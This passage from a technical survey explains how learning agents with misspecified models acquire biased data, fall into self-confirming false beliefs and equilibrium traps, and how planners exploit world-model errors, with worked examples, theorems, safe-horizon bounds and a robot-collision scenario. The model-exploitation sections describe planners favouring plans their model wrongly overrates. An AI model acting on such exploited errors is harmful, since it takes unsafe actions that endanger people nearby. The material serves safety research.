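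It fails for many other model classes. For example, suppose the agent considers only the slopes 0.5, 0.9 and 1. The best of these is 0.9, with a mean squared error of 2 m². Tests at 10 m/s lead the agent to a slope of 1, and the split becomes 3.33 = 2 + 0.33 + 1, so the cross term adds to the error. Tests at 5 m/s lead it to a slope of 0.5, and the split becomes 3.33 = 2 + 5.33 − 4, so the cross term offsets most of the estimation bias.

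Nonlinear models can behave in the same way, because the difference between two such models is generally not an adjustment the agent could have made to the best one. But the cross term can never bring the total below the misspecification bias, because no model in the class has a lower error than the best one.

In two of Tang and colleagues' simulations, one about locating signal sources and one about drug levels in blood, R-IDeA had the lowest error of the selection methods even though it chose the least representative data. R-IDeA selects tests that should make the errors offset each other. Representativeness is therefore a useful but incomplete guide to whether selected data will cause harm.

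### How large the error can become

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, bound the damage using two numbers. C is the largest ratio, at any input, between how common that input is in use and how common it was in training. The other number, ε, measures misspecification: some model in the class is within ε of the truth at every input. If the agent fits its model by least squares to n observations, then with probability at least 1 − δ its mean squared error in use is at most a constant times

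Cε² + C log(|F|/δ)/n,

where |F| is the number of models in the class. The result assumes a finite class and bounded outcomes.

The term that contains n shrinks as data accumulate. For a well-specified model it is the only term, so covariate shift has the same effect as a smaller sample. If C is 10, the agent needs about ten times as many observations for the same guarantee. The term Cε² doesn't shrink. Amortila and colleagues call this multiplication of ε² by C misspecification amplification, and prove that in the worst case the error of least squares comes arbitrarily close to Cε² even with unlimited data.

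In a rough version of their construction, the driver on her way to the airport has two models of her travel time. One is always wrong by 1 minute. The other is exactly right on 99 trips in 100 but wrong by 9.9 minutes on the hundredth, when it snows. Their mean squared errors are 1 and 0.98, so least squares will select the model that fails in snow, however many trips she records. If she then has to drive in snow every day, that model's mean squared error is 98, while the other's would still be 1. Snowy trips have become 100 times as common, and the error is almost 100 times ε².

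The braking example is much milder. C is 10 for the agent that runs nine tenths of its tests near the top speed. A line with a slope of 0.83 is off by at most 1.72 metres between 0 and 10 m/s, so the bound with unlimited data is 10 × 1.72², or about 29 m². The actual error is 2.5 m². For the agent that tests only at 10 m/s, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

Tang and colleagues refined the bound in 2026 by accounting for how the errors interact. They define A as the average of (f̂ − f̄)(f̄ − f*) over the training inputs, and B as the largest error of f̄ at any input. Their bound is C times the sum of B², a term that shrinks as n grows, and −√3A if A is positive or −2A if it is negative. They present this as tighter than the earlier result, but the term in A can lower the bound below CB² only when data are limited. With unlimited data, the learned model has the lowest training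 error in its class, so A cannot be positive.

Least squares causes part of the amplification. Amortila and colleagues propose a different fitting rule, disagreement-based regression, which compares two models only at inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold, such as 3ε. The driver's two models differ by that much only in snow, so she would compare them only on snowy trips and reject the one that fails there. With unlimited data, the method's error is at most 17ε², whatever the value of C. Amortila and colleagues also prove that the method can remove the amplification when an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions, as long as the record covers everything the candidate policies might do.

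But the method appears computationally intractable, and it still needs some data from the neglected cases. If the driver had never recorded a trip in snow, she would have had no evidence against either model.

### Simulated experiments

While these bounds describe what could happen, Sloman and colleagues simulated what does happen when a learner chooses its experiments by expected information gain. The data came from a quadratic curve with random noise, and the learner knew the amount of noise. In each of 1,000 simulations, the learner ran 100 experiments, either chosen for their expected information gain or drawn at random from 0 to 100, the range where it would later have to predict.

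Choosing experiments for their information gain reduced the learner's loss faster than random sampling when the learner fitted a quadratic or cubic model, though both methods ended at about the same loss. When it fitted a straight line, the chosen experiments led to worse predictions than random ones. The scoring rule and data source were the same in both cases, so the difference came from whether the model class contained the true function.

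The bias also grew with the degree of misspecification, measured as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the truth and the best model in the class. Sloman and colleagues found this both for straight lines fitted to quadratic curves and for quadratic models fitted to cubic ones. The same skewed data did more harm when the model was further from the truth, and restricting the data in other ways had a similar effect. The researchers had expected a worse model to choose worse experiments, but that can't explain the result, because in linear models the choice of experiments doesn't depend on the truth.

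The bias disappeared when the learner assumed noise with a standard deviation of 1,000 instead of the correct 100. Assuming more noise widened the learner's predictions, so they overlapped more with the truth, and the highest degree of misspecification across the simulations fell from 4.44 to 1.85. To check whether the learner had also chosen better experiments, Sloman and colleagues repeated the test with the experiments it had chosen under the correct noise level. The improvement was almost the same, so nearly all of it came from the wider predictions.

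Assuming more noise is a limited remedy because it reduces the loss without bringing the estimate closer to the best one. Sloman and colleagues measured loss by the negative log-likelihood, which rises less for a given error when the model predicts a wide range of outcomes. In the braking example, the extra squared error of 2.08 m² adds about 1.04 nats to the loss if the agent assumes noise of 1 metre, but only 0.01 nats if it assumes 10 metres. The slope still approaches 1 in both cases. Assuming more noise may prevent a reckless decision by making the agent less confident in its mistake. Sloman and colleagues acknowledge, however, that it weakens what the learner can conclude from limited data.

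They found the same pattern in a simulation of how people choose between gambles. The learner could ask a simulated person whether they would take any of 200 gambles, each offering some chance of a gain and otherwise a loss. It modeled people using a simple form of expected utility theory, in which they weigh each outcome by its probability, and estimated one parameter, how strongly they respond to larger sums.

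When the simulated people followed this theory, choosing informative questions led to faster learning and no bias. In other simulations they followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better. It allows people to distort probabilities and give losses extra weight. The learner then predicted their choices worse after asking the most informative questions than after asking random ones. More misspecification generally meant more bias, though less consistently than with the curves. The bias was smaller when the learner assumed that people's choices were more erratic than they actually were.

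A smaller set of simulations used yes-or-no outcomes and fitted a linear model when the true relationship was quadratic. Assuming more noise reduced the bias in these simulations but never eliminated it.

### Correcting the bias, and when it helps to leave it

An agent that knows how likely it was to select each observation can give more weight to those it was unlikely to select. The braking agent that runs nine tenths of its tests near the top speed could count each test below 9 m/s ten times and each test above 9 m/s about 0.11 times. With enough tests, its slope would return to 0.75.

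Farquhar and colleagues developed weights of this kind for a learner that picks unlabelled examples from a fixed pool and never picks the same one twice. They proved that the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the error for any fixed model. When they fitted a linear regression to nonlinear data, the weights brought the learner close to the best possible line after only a few observations.

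The results were different for a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that learned to classify images of handwritten digits. The weights removed the bias from the error estimates without making them noisier, yet the network trained with the weights performed slightly worse on new images. Farquhar and colleagues found similar or slightly worse performance with images of clothing, another type of network and a more balanced set of digits.

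Farquhar and colleagues explain this by overfitting. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training error is too low an estimate of its error on new examples. Active learning tends to select difficult examples, which makes the estimate too high. On the digits, the two biases were similar in size and partly cancelled, so removing the selection bias exposed the bias from overfitting. They therefore recommend correcting the selection bias when a model has little room to overfit, and almost always when evaluating a model that has already been trained.

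In *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation on networks that favour simple functions when data are scarce. These networks overfitted much less than one of the kinds Farquhar and colleagues had used, so correcting the bias should have helped. Murray and colleagues used nine regression data sets, repeating each experiment 40 times, and found that the correction did not improve predictions on new data.

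Murray and colleagues suggest that flexible networks gain little from the correction because its weights make training more variable, which offsets the benefit of removing the bias. On this view, overfitting is a form of variance, so it adds to the error and cannot cancel a bias. They did not test this hypothesis separately. Whether or not it is correct, active learning bias did these networks little measurable harm.

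These experiments provide little evidence about an agent that ignores part of its environment altogether. The weights remove the bias only if every example in the pool has some chance of selection, so Farquhar and colleagues had to replace the usual rule of always taking the highest-scoring example with a random choice that favours high scores. The braking agent that always takes the highest-scoring test has no chance of testing a speed below 10 m/s. It has no results from those speeds to count more heavily, so no weighting of its 25 tests can bring the slope back to 0.75.

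## How a false belief sustains itself

The braking agent keeps its wrong slope because it never tests the speeds at which the slope fails. An agent with a sound model class can also keep a false belief if it stops trying an option too early.

### One bad result

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. Option A always gives a reward of 0. Option B's reward is normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The agent knows all of this except B's mean, about which it starts with no opinion. It tries B once. If the reward is negative, its best estimate of B's mean is below 0, so it switches to A permanently.

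This happens with a probability of 0.31. Agents that switch believe, on average, that B yields −1.28, and they forgo an average reward of 1 in every later round. They never discover that their belief about B is wrong, because A keeps yielding 0, as they expected.

When the first payoff is positive, the agent's estimate is also wrong, at 2.02 on average, but the agent keeps choosing B and further payoffs bring the estimate closer to 1. An underestimate stops the agent from collecting the data that would correct it, while an overestimate leads it to collect more. Researchers call this asymmetry the hot stove effect. If the option is dangerous, though, the agent may correct its overestimate only by having an accident.

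A good first result only partly protects against abandoning B. An agent that keeps a running average and switches to A as soon as that average turns negative has a probability of about 0.47 of eventually abandoning B.

Earlier theory assumed that a bad impression makes the learner avoid an option altogether. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) proves that sampling the option less is enough to bias the learner's belief. For example, a firm that thinks poorly of one university's graduates may still hire a few of them when it can't fill its posts from elsewhere. Suppose our agent takes ten more samples of B after a positive first payoff but only one more after a negative one, then averages all the payoffs. Its final estimate will average 0.71 instead of 1, because a negative first payoff makes up half of the final average, while a positive one makes up only one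 eleventh.

The result holds for any distribution of payoffs. In expectation, the overall average will be too low if the learner takes a larger second sample when the first sample's average is higher, and too high if it takes a smaller one. The same is true if the learner gives more weight to recent payoffs. The bias grows with the noise in the payoffs and shrinks as the learner collects more samples.

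A Bayesian learner allows for the small sample after a bad start, and Denrell shows that this removes the bias on average. Across many such learners facing different options, the mean belief equals the prior mean. But if the prior and the payoffs are both normal, most learners still end up below that mean, while a minority end up far enough above it to keep the average unchanged.

### Self-confirming and Berk-Nash equilibrium

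Economists call a stable outcome of this kind of learning a self-confirming equilibrium. The agent's actions are the best ones given its beliefs, and its beliefs agree with everything those actions let it observe, but its beliefs about actions it doesn't take can be wrong. The agent that has settled on option A is in a self-confirming equilibrium because it is right about A and never gets any evidence about B.

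*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026), a review of the theory, points out that an agent whose false belief sustains itself may have a correct model of its situation and lack only the data. If its model class excludes the truth, the agent may also misinterpret the data it has. Esponda and Pouzo introduced Berk-Nash equilibrium in 2016 to cover this case. It is named after the Nash equilibrium of game theory and Robert Berk, who worked out in 1966 where the beliefs of a Bayesian with a wrong model settle.

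Let Q(y | a) be the true probability of outcome y after action a, and let Q<sub>θ</sub>(y | a) be the probability that the agent's model gives it when the parameters are θ. K(θ, a) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. If the agent takes each action a in a share σ(a) of all rounds, the best-fitting parameters are

Θ(σ) = the values of θ that minimise Σ σ(a) K(θ, a), summed over all actions a.

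The pattern of behaviour σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if the agent can hold some belief about θ such that

- every action it takes has the highest expected payoff under that belief, and
- the belief gives positive probability only to parameters in Θ(σ).

The agent's behaviour determines which parameters fit best, as the choice of test speeds determined the braking agent's slope. For a false belief to sustain itself, those parameters must also make that behaviour seem best to the agent.

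### A trap with perfect predictions

*Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses an effort a of 0, 1 or 2 for a task. The effort lowers its payoff by a/2, and success raises it by a. The true chances of success are 1/12, 1/2 and 9/10 respectively, so an effort of 2 is best.

The agent underestimates how much effort matters. It believes that its chances of success at the three levels of effort, from lowest to highest, are 1/3 + ψ, 1/2 + ψ and 2/3 + ψ, where ψ is its unknown skill, between −1/4 and 1/4. If it makes no effort for a long time, it succeeds on average once in 12 attempts and concludes that ψ is −1/4. The table shows what it then expects from each level of effort.

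| Effort | True chance of success | Chance the agent expects | True average payoff | Payoff the agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.80 | −0.17 |

Given these expectations, the agent's best choice is to make no effort, so it continues to make none and keeps succeeding once in 12 attempts, exactly as it predicts. If it had made an effort of 2 from the start, it would have estimated ψ at 0.23 and correctly continued with an effort of 2. Both patterns are Berk-Nash equilibria. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if the agent's initial belief rules out no value of ψ in the range, the agent has a positive chance of settling into either one.

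The agent would escape this cycle if it kept its effort at 1 for long enough. It would then succeed half the time, raise its estimate of ψ to 0, and expect a payoff of 1/3 from an effort of 2. But it has no reason to try this, because it thinks it already knows its skill and can use that to predict the results of more effort.

### A seller who cannot settle

The same paper describes a monopolist that sets a price of 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 for each new customer. A customer buys if the product is worth at least the price to them. These values are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the monopolist overestimates how much they vary. It believes they are spread evenly either between 0 and 8 (the low range) or between 2 and 10 (the high range). The working is in a supplement, but the revenue per customer is easy to calculate.

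| Price | True revenue | Revenue under the low range | Revenue under the high range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.88 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.88 | 3.13 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.63 |

A monopolist who cares only about the next sale will charge 5 if it thinks the high range is more likely, and 4 if it thinks the low range is.

At a price of 5, half the customers buy. The low range predicts that three in eight will buy and the high range predicts five in eight, so they fit equally badly. Each sale multiplies the odds in favour of the high range by 5/3, and each refusal multiplies them by 3/5. Because sales and refusals are equally common, the odds have no overall trend, but they keep rising and falling. Sooner or later a run of refusals will convince the monopolist that the low range is right, and it will cut its price to 4.

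At a price of 4, three quarters of the customers buy. This is exactly what the high range predicts, while the low range predicts a half. The monopolist therefore returns to believing the high range and raises its price to 5 again, even though a price of 4 earns 20% more.

The only Berk-Nash equilibrium is to charge 5, yet the monopolist never settles on 5 permanently. It keeps switching back to 4 for periods that are short on average, but the periods when it charges 5 become so long that the share of customers who face that price approaches 100%. Esponda and Pouzo note that, in general, an action's share of all rounds can approach 100% even though the agent keeps switching away from it.

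### Which actions can last

The monopolist example shows that an action can be a Berk-Nash equilibrium without behaviour ever settling on it. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if an agent eventually takes the same action for ever, that action must be a *uniform* Berk-Nash equilibrium, which means it is best under every best-fitting explanation, not just one. (If several of these explanations predict the same outcomes for the action, it only has to be best under some belief about which of them is true.) A price of 5 fails this test because it is best under the high range but not under the low range.

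The proof generalises what happens to the monopolist. If the agent took the action forever, its data would sometimes, by chance, favour each of the tied explanations by a wide margin. One of these swings would eventually make a different action look better.

A second theorem identifies which equilibria are stable. An equilibrium is *uniformly strict* if its action is the only best choice under every belief that gives weight only to the best-fitting explanations. Fudenberg and colleagues show that these are exactly the actions an agent will settle on with probability as close to 1 as desired, if its beliefs start close enough to those explanations. Making no effort in the earlier example is uniformly strict, so once the agent is confident enough that it lacks skill, it will probably never change its mind.

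Both theorems hold no matter how much the agent cares about the future. As its beliefs settle, the agent expects to learn less and less from trying other actions, so even a far-sighted agent ends up choosing the action that looks best for the current round.

### Whether experimentation helps

An agent that values future payoffs may accept a loss now to learn something useful. If its model class contains the truth, this willingness normally protects it from the traps described so far. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, consider an agent that thinks one of two payoff functions is true. If one of them is, and if each function's best action helps to tell the two apart, a patient enough agent will settle on the truly best action with probability 1.

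Patience is much less reliable when the agent's model class excludes the truth. Suppose a risky option pays 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing, while a safe option always pays 0.4. The agent believes the risky option's chance of paying is either 1/4 or 3/4. Each win triples the odds on 3/4 and each loss divides them by three, so the odds rise and fall with no trend. Eventually the agent becomes so sure of 1/4 that trying the risky option again no longer seems worthwhile, and it takes the safe option from then on.

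A more patient agent will keep choosing the better option for longer, but the 2021 paper by Fudenberg and colleagues implies that it will still give that option up with probability 1. If the agent's model class were correct, its chance of getting stuck on the wrong option would approach zero as it became more patient.

Patience can even make the agent worse off. In the 2017 paper's main example, a seller can charge a low, middle or high price. It believes that one of the extreme prices earns 1 and the other −3, but doesn't know which is which. It also believes that the middle price earns 0 either way, so it would learn nothing by charging that price. In fact, both extremes earn −1.3 and the middle price earns −0.3 (the paper rescales prices and profits, so only the differences matter).

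When the seller charges the high price, it earns −1.3 on average, which is closer to −3 than to 1, so it concludes that the low price must be the good one. When it tries the low price, it concludes for the same reason that the high price must be the good one. An impatient seller becomes unsure and settles on the middle price, which happens to be the best choice. A patient seller thinks that finding the good extreme is worth the cost, so it switches between the extremes forever and never charges the middle price. It earns 1 less per unit of time than the impatient seller.

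The seller's beliefs settle if the discount rate is above 6/σ² but not if it is below, where σ measures the noise in the seller's profits. The discount rate is the rate at which future payoffs lose value for the seller, so a patient seller has a low one. Fudenberg and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent's beliefs settle at one discount rate, they also settle at every higher one. The agent's beliefs settle at every discount rate if one of the two payoff functions is at least as close to the truth as the other for every action. The patient seller's beliefs don't settle because each function is closer to the truth at the price the seller would avoid when believing that function.

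Experimentation therefore helps if the agent's model can account for the results. The patient seller collects plenty of informative data about both extremes, but it cannot conclude that both are bad, because it gave that possibility zero probability from the start.

### Aversion to unknown odds

Some agents are also reluctant to experiment because they dislike options whose odds they don't know, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2017), in *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases*, argue that this aversion makes bad habits more likely to last. An agent learns the odds of the actions it takes often but remains unsure about the others, so it has an extra reason to keep choosing the familiar ones, which the paper calls "certainty traps".

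In the running example, an agent bets on the color of a ball drawn from an urn. A third of the balls are black, and the rest are yellow or green in unknown proportions. In each round, the agent bets on black or yellow and learns only whether it won 1 euro. Suppose it thinks the share of yellow balls is equally likely to be zero or two thirds. If it is indifferent to ambiguity, it values a bet on yellow at 1/3 of a euro, the same as a bet on black. It might as well try yellow, since a single win would show that yellow is the better bet.

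An ambiguity-averse agent averages a concave function of the expected payoffs, which gives more weight to the bad cases. Suppose that function is the square root and the agent thinks the share of yellow balls is equally likely to be zero or two thirds. It then values the bet on yellow at (½√(2/3))² = 1/6 of a euro and the bet on black at 1/3, so it is more likely to choose black. Bets on black win a third of the time regardless of how many balls are yellow, so the agent learns nothing about the yellow share from them. If two thirds of the balls are in fact yellow, an agent that keeps betting on black wins half as often as it could.

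Battigalli and colleagues find that behaviour and beliefs eventually settle into a self-confirming equilibrium, and that such equilibria become more stable as ambiguity aversion increases. They also give an example in which more ambiguity aversion makes the agent less likely to end up with the best action. They require the agent to consider at least one model that makes the same predictions as the true model about everything it will observe, but it need not consider the true model itself. The monopolist does not meet this condition at a price of 5, because both its models predict the wrong share of buyers.

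### How small errors grow

Esponda and Pouzo review 2023 results by Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii showing that a slightly wrong model can lead to very wrong beliefs. In one example, a person tests her own ability, which is either low or high. More effort makes the test more informative but is more demanding, so she reduces her effort as she becomes surer of the answer.

For example, suppose that at effort a she passes with probability 0.5 + 0.2a if her ability is low and 0.5 + 0.4a if it is high. Her only mistake is to think the first term is 0.49. If her ability is low and her effort has fallen to 0.04, she passes 50.8% of the time. She would expect 49.8% with low ability and 50.6% with high ability, so her results fit high ability better.

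Her mistake would be too small to matter if she put in more effort. But whenever she comes close to the correct belief, she reduces her effort until the mistake outweighs what she could learn from the test, so she can't settle on the truth. If she mistakenly becomes confident that her ability is high, however, her low effort keeps producing results that support this belief. With more than two possible abilities, her beliefs converge on the highest, whatever the truth is. A smaller mistake has the same effect, but at a lower level of effort.

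Learning can also make decisions steadily worse. In a model that Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack published in 2018, a worker's output equals the sum of his ability and his effort, multiplied by an unknown return. Suppose his ability is 1 but he is certain it is 2, the true return is 1, and he tries to maximize his output minus a²/2, where a is his effort. The best effort is then 1. If he starts there, he produces 2 instead of the 3 he would expect if the return were 1, and he concludes that the return is only 2/3. He cuts his effort to 2/3, produces less, and lowers his estimate to 0.625. His effort eventually settles at about 0.618, where his output is exactly what he predicts.

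Other recent work describes agents whose actions never settle. In an example that goes back to Yaw Nyarko in 1991, a monopolist with a wrong demand curve can charge 2 or 10, and each price produces data that make the other look better. In 2021, Ignacio Esponda, Demian Pouzo and Yuichi Yamamoto developed methods for finding how often such an agent takes each action in the long run. Esponda and Pouzo use these methods to show that Nyarko's monopolist keeps switching forever but charges 10 in only one round in 36.

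### What the theorems assume

The agents in these theorems update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They face the same decision in every round, and each outcome depends only on the current action. But in many tasks for a robot or a game-playing program, an action also changes the situation the agent faces next. Economists have extended Berk-Nash equilibrium to such problems, but the review does not cover that work.

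The 2021 theorems also assume finitely many actions and outcomes, and an agent that knows which outcomes can occur. Its prior must not put too little probability near any model it considers. The 2017 results apply in continuous time to an agent that considers only two payoff functions and knows how noisy its payoffs are. All these results describe long-run behavior, which an agent may need a very large number of rounds to reach.

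There is some reason to expect neural networks to behave like Bayesian agents, even though they don't update by Bayes' rule. Esponda and Pouzo note that, for independent data from a fixed source, choosing the parameters that make the data most likely leads to the same best-fitting parameters as Bayesian updating. Many of the review's results also hold for an agent that doesn't choose the best action, as long as its choices depend on its beliefs in a sufficiently regular way. The theory is therefore a plausible guide to agents with learned world models, though this doesn't prove that they will behave as it predicts.

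### When an agent gives up its model

None of these agents ever doubts its model class. Esponda and Pouzo explain that the theory takes the class as given and assumes that the evidence never directly falsifies it. They mention active research on how agents select and replace their models, and on how agents should decide when they suspect their models are wrong, but leave both topics to other reviews.

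The patient seller could switch between two prices forever without becoming suspicious, which may seem odd. Fudenberg and colleagues (2017) offer two answers. The seller considers any sequence of profits possible, however unlikely, so a strict Bayesian need not reject the model. Alternatively, the results may describe what happens before the seller runs a test that leads it to reject the model.

Such a test would work well for the monopolist who alternates between 4 and 5. Out of 400 customers who face a price of 5, about 200 will buy. The low range predicts 150 and the high range 250, each with a standard deviation of about 10. The actual number is therefore five standard deviations away from both predictions, and the monopolist could see that neither of its models is right. It would still need a reason to run the test, since Bayes' rule only compares the two models with each other.

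The agent that makes no effort could run the same test every day without finding anything wrong. It expects to succeed once in 12 attempts, and it does. The overconfident worker's output also matches his prediction. To discover their mistakes, both would have to choose a level of effort they believe is wasteful and keep it up long enough to compare the results with their predictions.

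## How planning turns model errors into unsafe actions

The agents in the economic examples choose among a few actions, and most of their false beliefs last because they underrate an option and stop trying it. An agent that plans with a world model may compare thousands of action sequences before it acts. It carries out the one with the best predicted result, and that prediction is often better than the real result would be.

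### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good plans, and its model's errors in predicting their values are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For any plan picked in advance, the prediction is right on average. But the planner picks the plan with the highest prediction, and the highest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5. The average is about 1.5 with 10 plans and 3.9 with 10,000, so the more plans the planner compares, the more it overestimates the one it picks.

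The same selection makes even well-calibrated error bars unreliable for the chosen plan. The chance that the model overrates a given plan by more than 2 is 2.3%, but for the plan the planner picks, it is 90%. Wang and colleagues argue that, for world models in general, good calibration on average doesn't prove good calibration for the plans an agent carries out, because planning keeps selecting the most favorable predictions.

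So far the planner has lost nothing, because all the plans were equally good. It starts to lose when the model is less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose 90 of the plans stay in familiar territory, where the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other ten pass through regions the agent has never visited, where the standard deviation is 1. If all the plans are still equally good, the planner will pick an unfamiliar one 99% of the time. Even if every unfamiliar plan is actually worse by 1, the planner will still pick an unfamiliar one about two times in three. This is because the model overestimates the highest-scoring familiar plan by only about 0.25, but the highest-scoring unfamiliar plan by about 1.5.

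Real errors aren't independent. Similar plans share most of their errors, so 10,000 small variations on one route give the planner far fewer than 10,000 chances to be misled. An error that raises every prediction equally doesn't change which plan the planner chooses. But the difference between familiar and unfamiliar regions is realistic, because an agent that learns from a fixed record of past behaviour has data only on the actions that someone took, while its planner can consider any action.

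### Model exploitation

The braking agent from the earlier example ran all its tests at 10 m/s and learned that stopping distance in metres equals speed in metres per second. It now has to stop before an obstacle 30 metres away, and it can start braking from either 10 or 20 m/s. The model predicts stopping distances of 10 and 20 metres respectively, so the agent prefers the faster approach, which saves time. In fact, the car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If it slows at a constant rate, it will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s.

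*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation by reversals of this kind. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Let J<sub>T</sub>(π) be the total reward that policy π earns on average if the world behaves as transition model T describes, with later rewards discounted. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if the available policies include a π and a π′ such that

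J<sub>T</sub>(π) > J<sub>T</sub>(π′) and J<sub>T′</sub>(π′) > J<sub>T′</sub>(π).

The agent prefers policy π′ under its model T′, although policy π is better in the real world T. The definition concerns only how policies are ranked, so a model that overestimated every policy's value by the same amount would not meet it.

The main theorem shows that if the agent can adjust the probabilities of its actions slightly in any direction, its model is exploitable unless it ranks every pair of policies the same way as their real values, ties included. The only other exception is when all policies have the same value, either in the model or in reality. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this.

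The proof concerns small changes to a policy. If a change raises a policy's value in the model but lowers it in reality, the model ranks the policies before and after the change in the wrong order. If no such change exists for any policy, the model must rank all policies in the same order as their real values. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions.

Restricting an agent to a short list of permitted policies provides a limited guarantee when its reward function is wrong, but not when its world model is wrong. Joar Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that for almost any finite list of policies, there is a reward function that ranks them differently from the true one but never reverses the order of any two. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows by a counterexample that the equivalent result does not hold for world models.

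In the counterexample, an agent starts in one of two rooms with equal probability and can press a left or a right button. It earns 1 for pressing left in the first room or right in the second. The three policies on the list are to always press the rewarded button, never press it, or press left everywhere. The first earns the maximum, the second earns nothing, and the third falls in between, however the agent moves between the rooms. Every possible world model therefore ranks the policies the same way, so the list offers no pair of models whose rankings differ without reversing the order of two policies. The paper says that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets", but no exploitation occurs in this example, because even a completely wrong model would rank the policies correctly.

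The unavoidability theorem is also weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. The reversed pairs in its proof may be almost identical policies with almost identical values, and a planner might never choose either policy. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety in practice. But a model that reverses no pairs can still lead to an accident, because a policy's value includes only what the reward function measures.

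### How far ahead a planner can safely look

A more useful result ignores small reversals. Call two models ε-exploitable if they disagree about a pair of policies and each prefers its own favourite by more than ε. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two models give to what happens next (the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1). *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that no reversal larger than ε can occur as long as the planning horizon is at most

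H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ].

The horizon here is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which each further step discounts a reward. It is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. The table gives the safe horizon if the designer accepts reversals of up to 1, the maximum reward for a single step.

| Largest model error δ | Safe horizon (steps) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 |
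| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 33 |
| 0.0001 | 101 |

To look ten times further ahead, the agent needs a model that is about a hundred times more accurate.

The paper uses another pair of buttons to show that no better formula is possible without further assumptions. One button keeps the agent where it earns 1 per step. The other does the same, but each press has a 1% chance of sending the agent somewhere it earns nothing forever. The agent's model swaps the two. At a horizon of 11 steps, the safe button is worth 11 and the risky one 10, so the model rates the risky button higher by exactly 1. This gap is larger at any longer horizon.

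Within the safe horizon, the model's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most ε, so an agent that follows the policy with the highest estimated value loses at most 2ε compared with the best policy. But δ is the *largest* error anywhere in the model. If the model is completely wrong about a single action in a single unvisited room, δ is 1 and the safe horizon is two steps. The theorem is therefore mainly useful when the model is slightly wrong everywhere, rather than excellent in most places and badly wrong in one. The agent also can't compute δ without knowing the true environment.

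### From a hidden obstacle to a collision

Planning can also go wrong because the agent has lost a fact it once observed. Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a robot approaching an obstacle hidden from its view. Suppose, for instance, that the robot works in a warehouse and earns a reward for quick deliveries. Its camera records a trolley rolling out of sight behind a shelf.

The robot can't store everything it has seen, so its model compresses past observations into an internal state. During training, objects behind shelves almost never affected delivery times. The model therefore predicts the same reward for a history with a trolley behind the shelf as for one without, and it can merge the two into one state without doing worse at the task. Wang and colleagues distinguish information sufficient for the task from information sufficient for safety. The merged state contains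 enough information to predict the reward, but not enough to tell a safe route from an unsafe one.

From the merged state, the model predicts an empty aisle. The planner correctly finds that an empty aisle is faster than a detour, so the robot takes the aisle. The trolley rolls out when the robot is two metres away, and the brakes respond too late. Searching more plans would not have helped, because every plan starts from a state with no trolley. If the trolley had stayed behind the shelf, the robot would have recorded a fast delivery, and the next model update would have made the aisle look even better.

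A model is especially likely to drop such facts if it keeps only what a task requires. MuZero's training, for example, doesn't require it to retain information that its search doesn't need. A model that reconstructs whole images isn't limited to what the task requires, but it can use its capacity on a predictable background and still lose the detail that matters.

We can't tell from the collision alone where the chain of errors began. Wang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest stage at which safety-relevant information went wrong, which here is the robot's memory. If the training data had contained no hidden trolleys, the earliest stage would have been the data.

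*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) cites a similar real accident, in which a robotaxi failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person along. The paper lists this as a serious case of model exploitation. Its description better fits a car whose internal state left out the trapped pedestrian than a planner whose search found and favoured a wrong prediction, but in either case the planner acted on the error.

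### Asking about accidents that haven't happened

An agent can learn from experience that a place is dangerous only by going there, which is unsafe. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the agent instead imagine dangerous behaviour and ask a person to judge it. The method, ReQueST, learns a model of what the person wants, which predicts whether each step is good, unsafe or neutral.

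The method searches for four kinds of imagined behaviour: those on which several copies of the reward model disagree, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like anything a person has already judged. Because planners tend to choose behaviour that the reward model overrates, the search for the highest reward is likely to find such errors. The person can then correct them before the agent acts on them.

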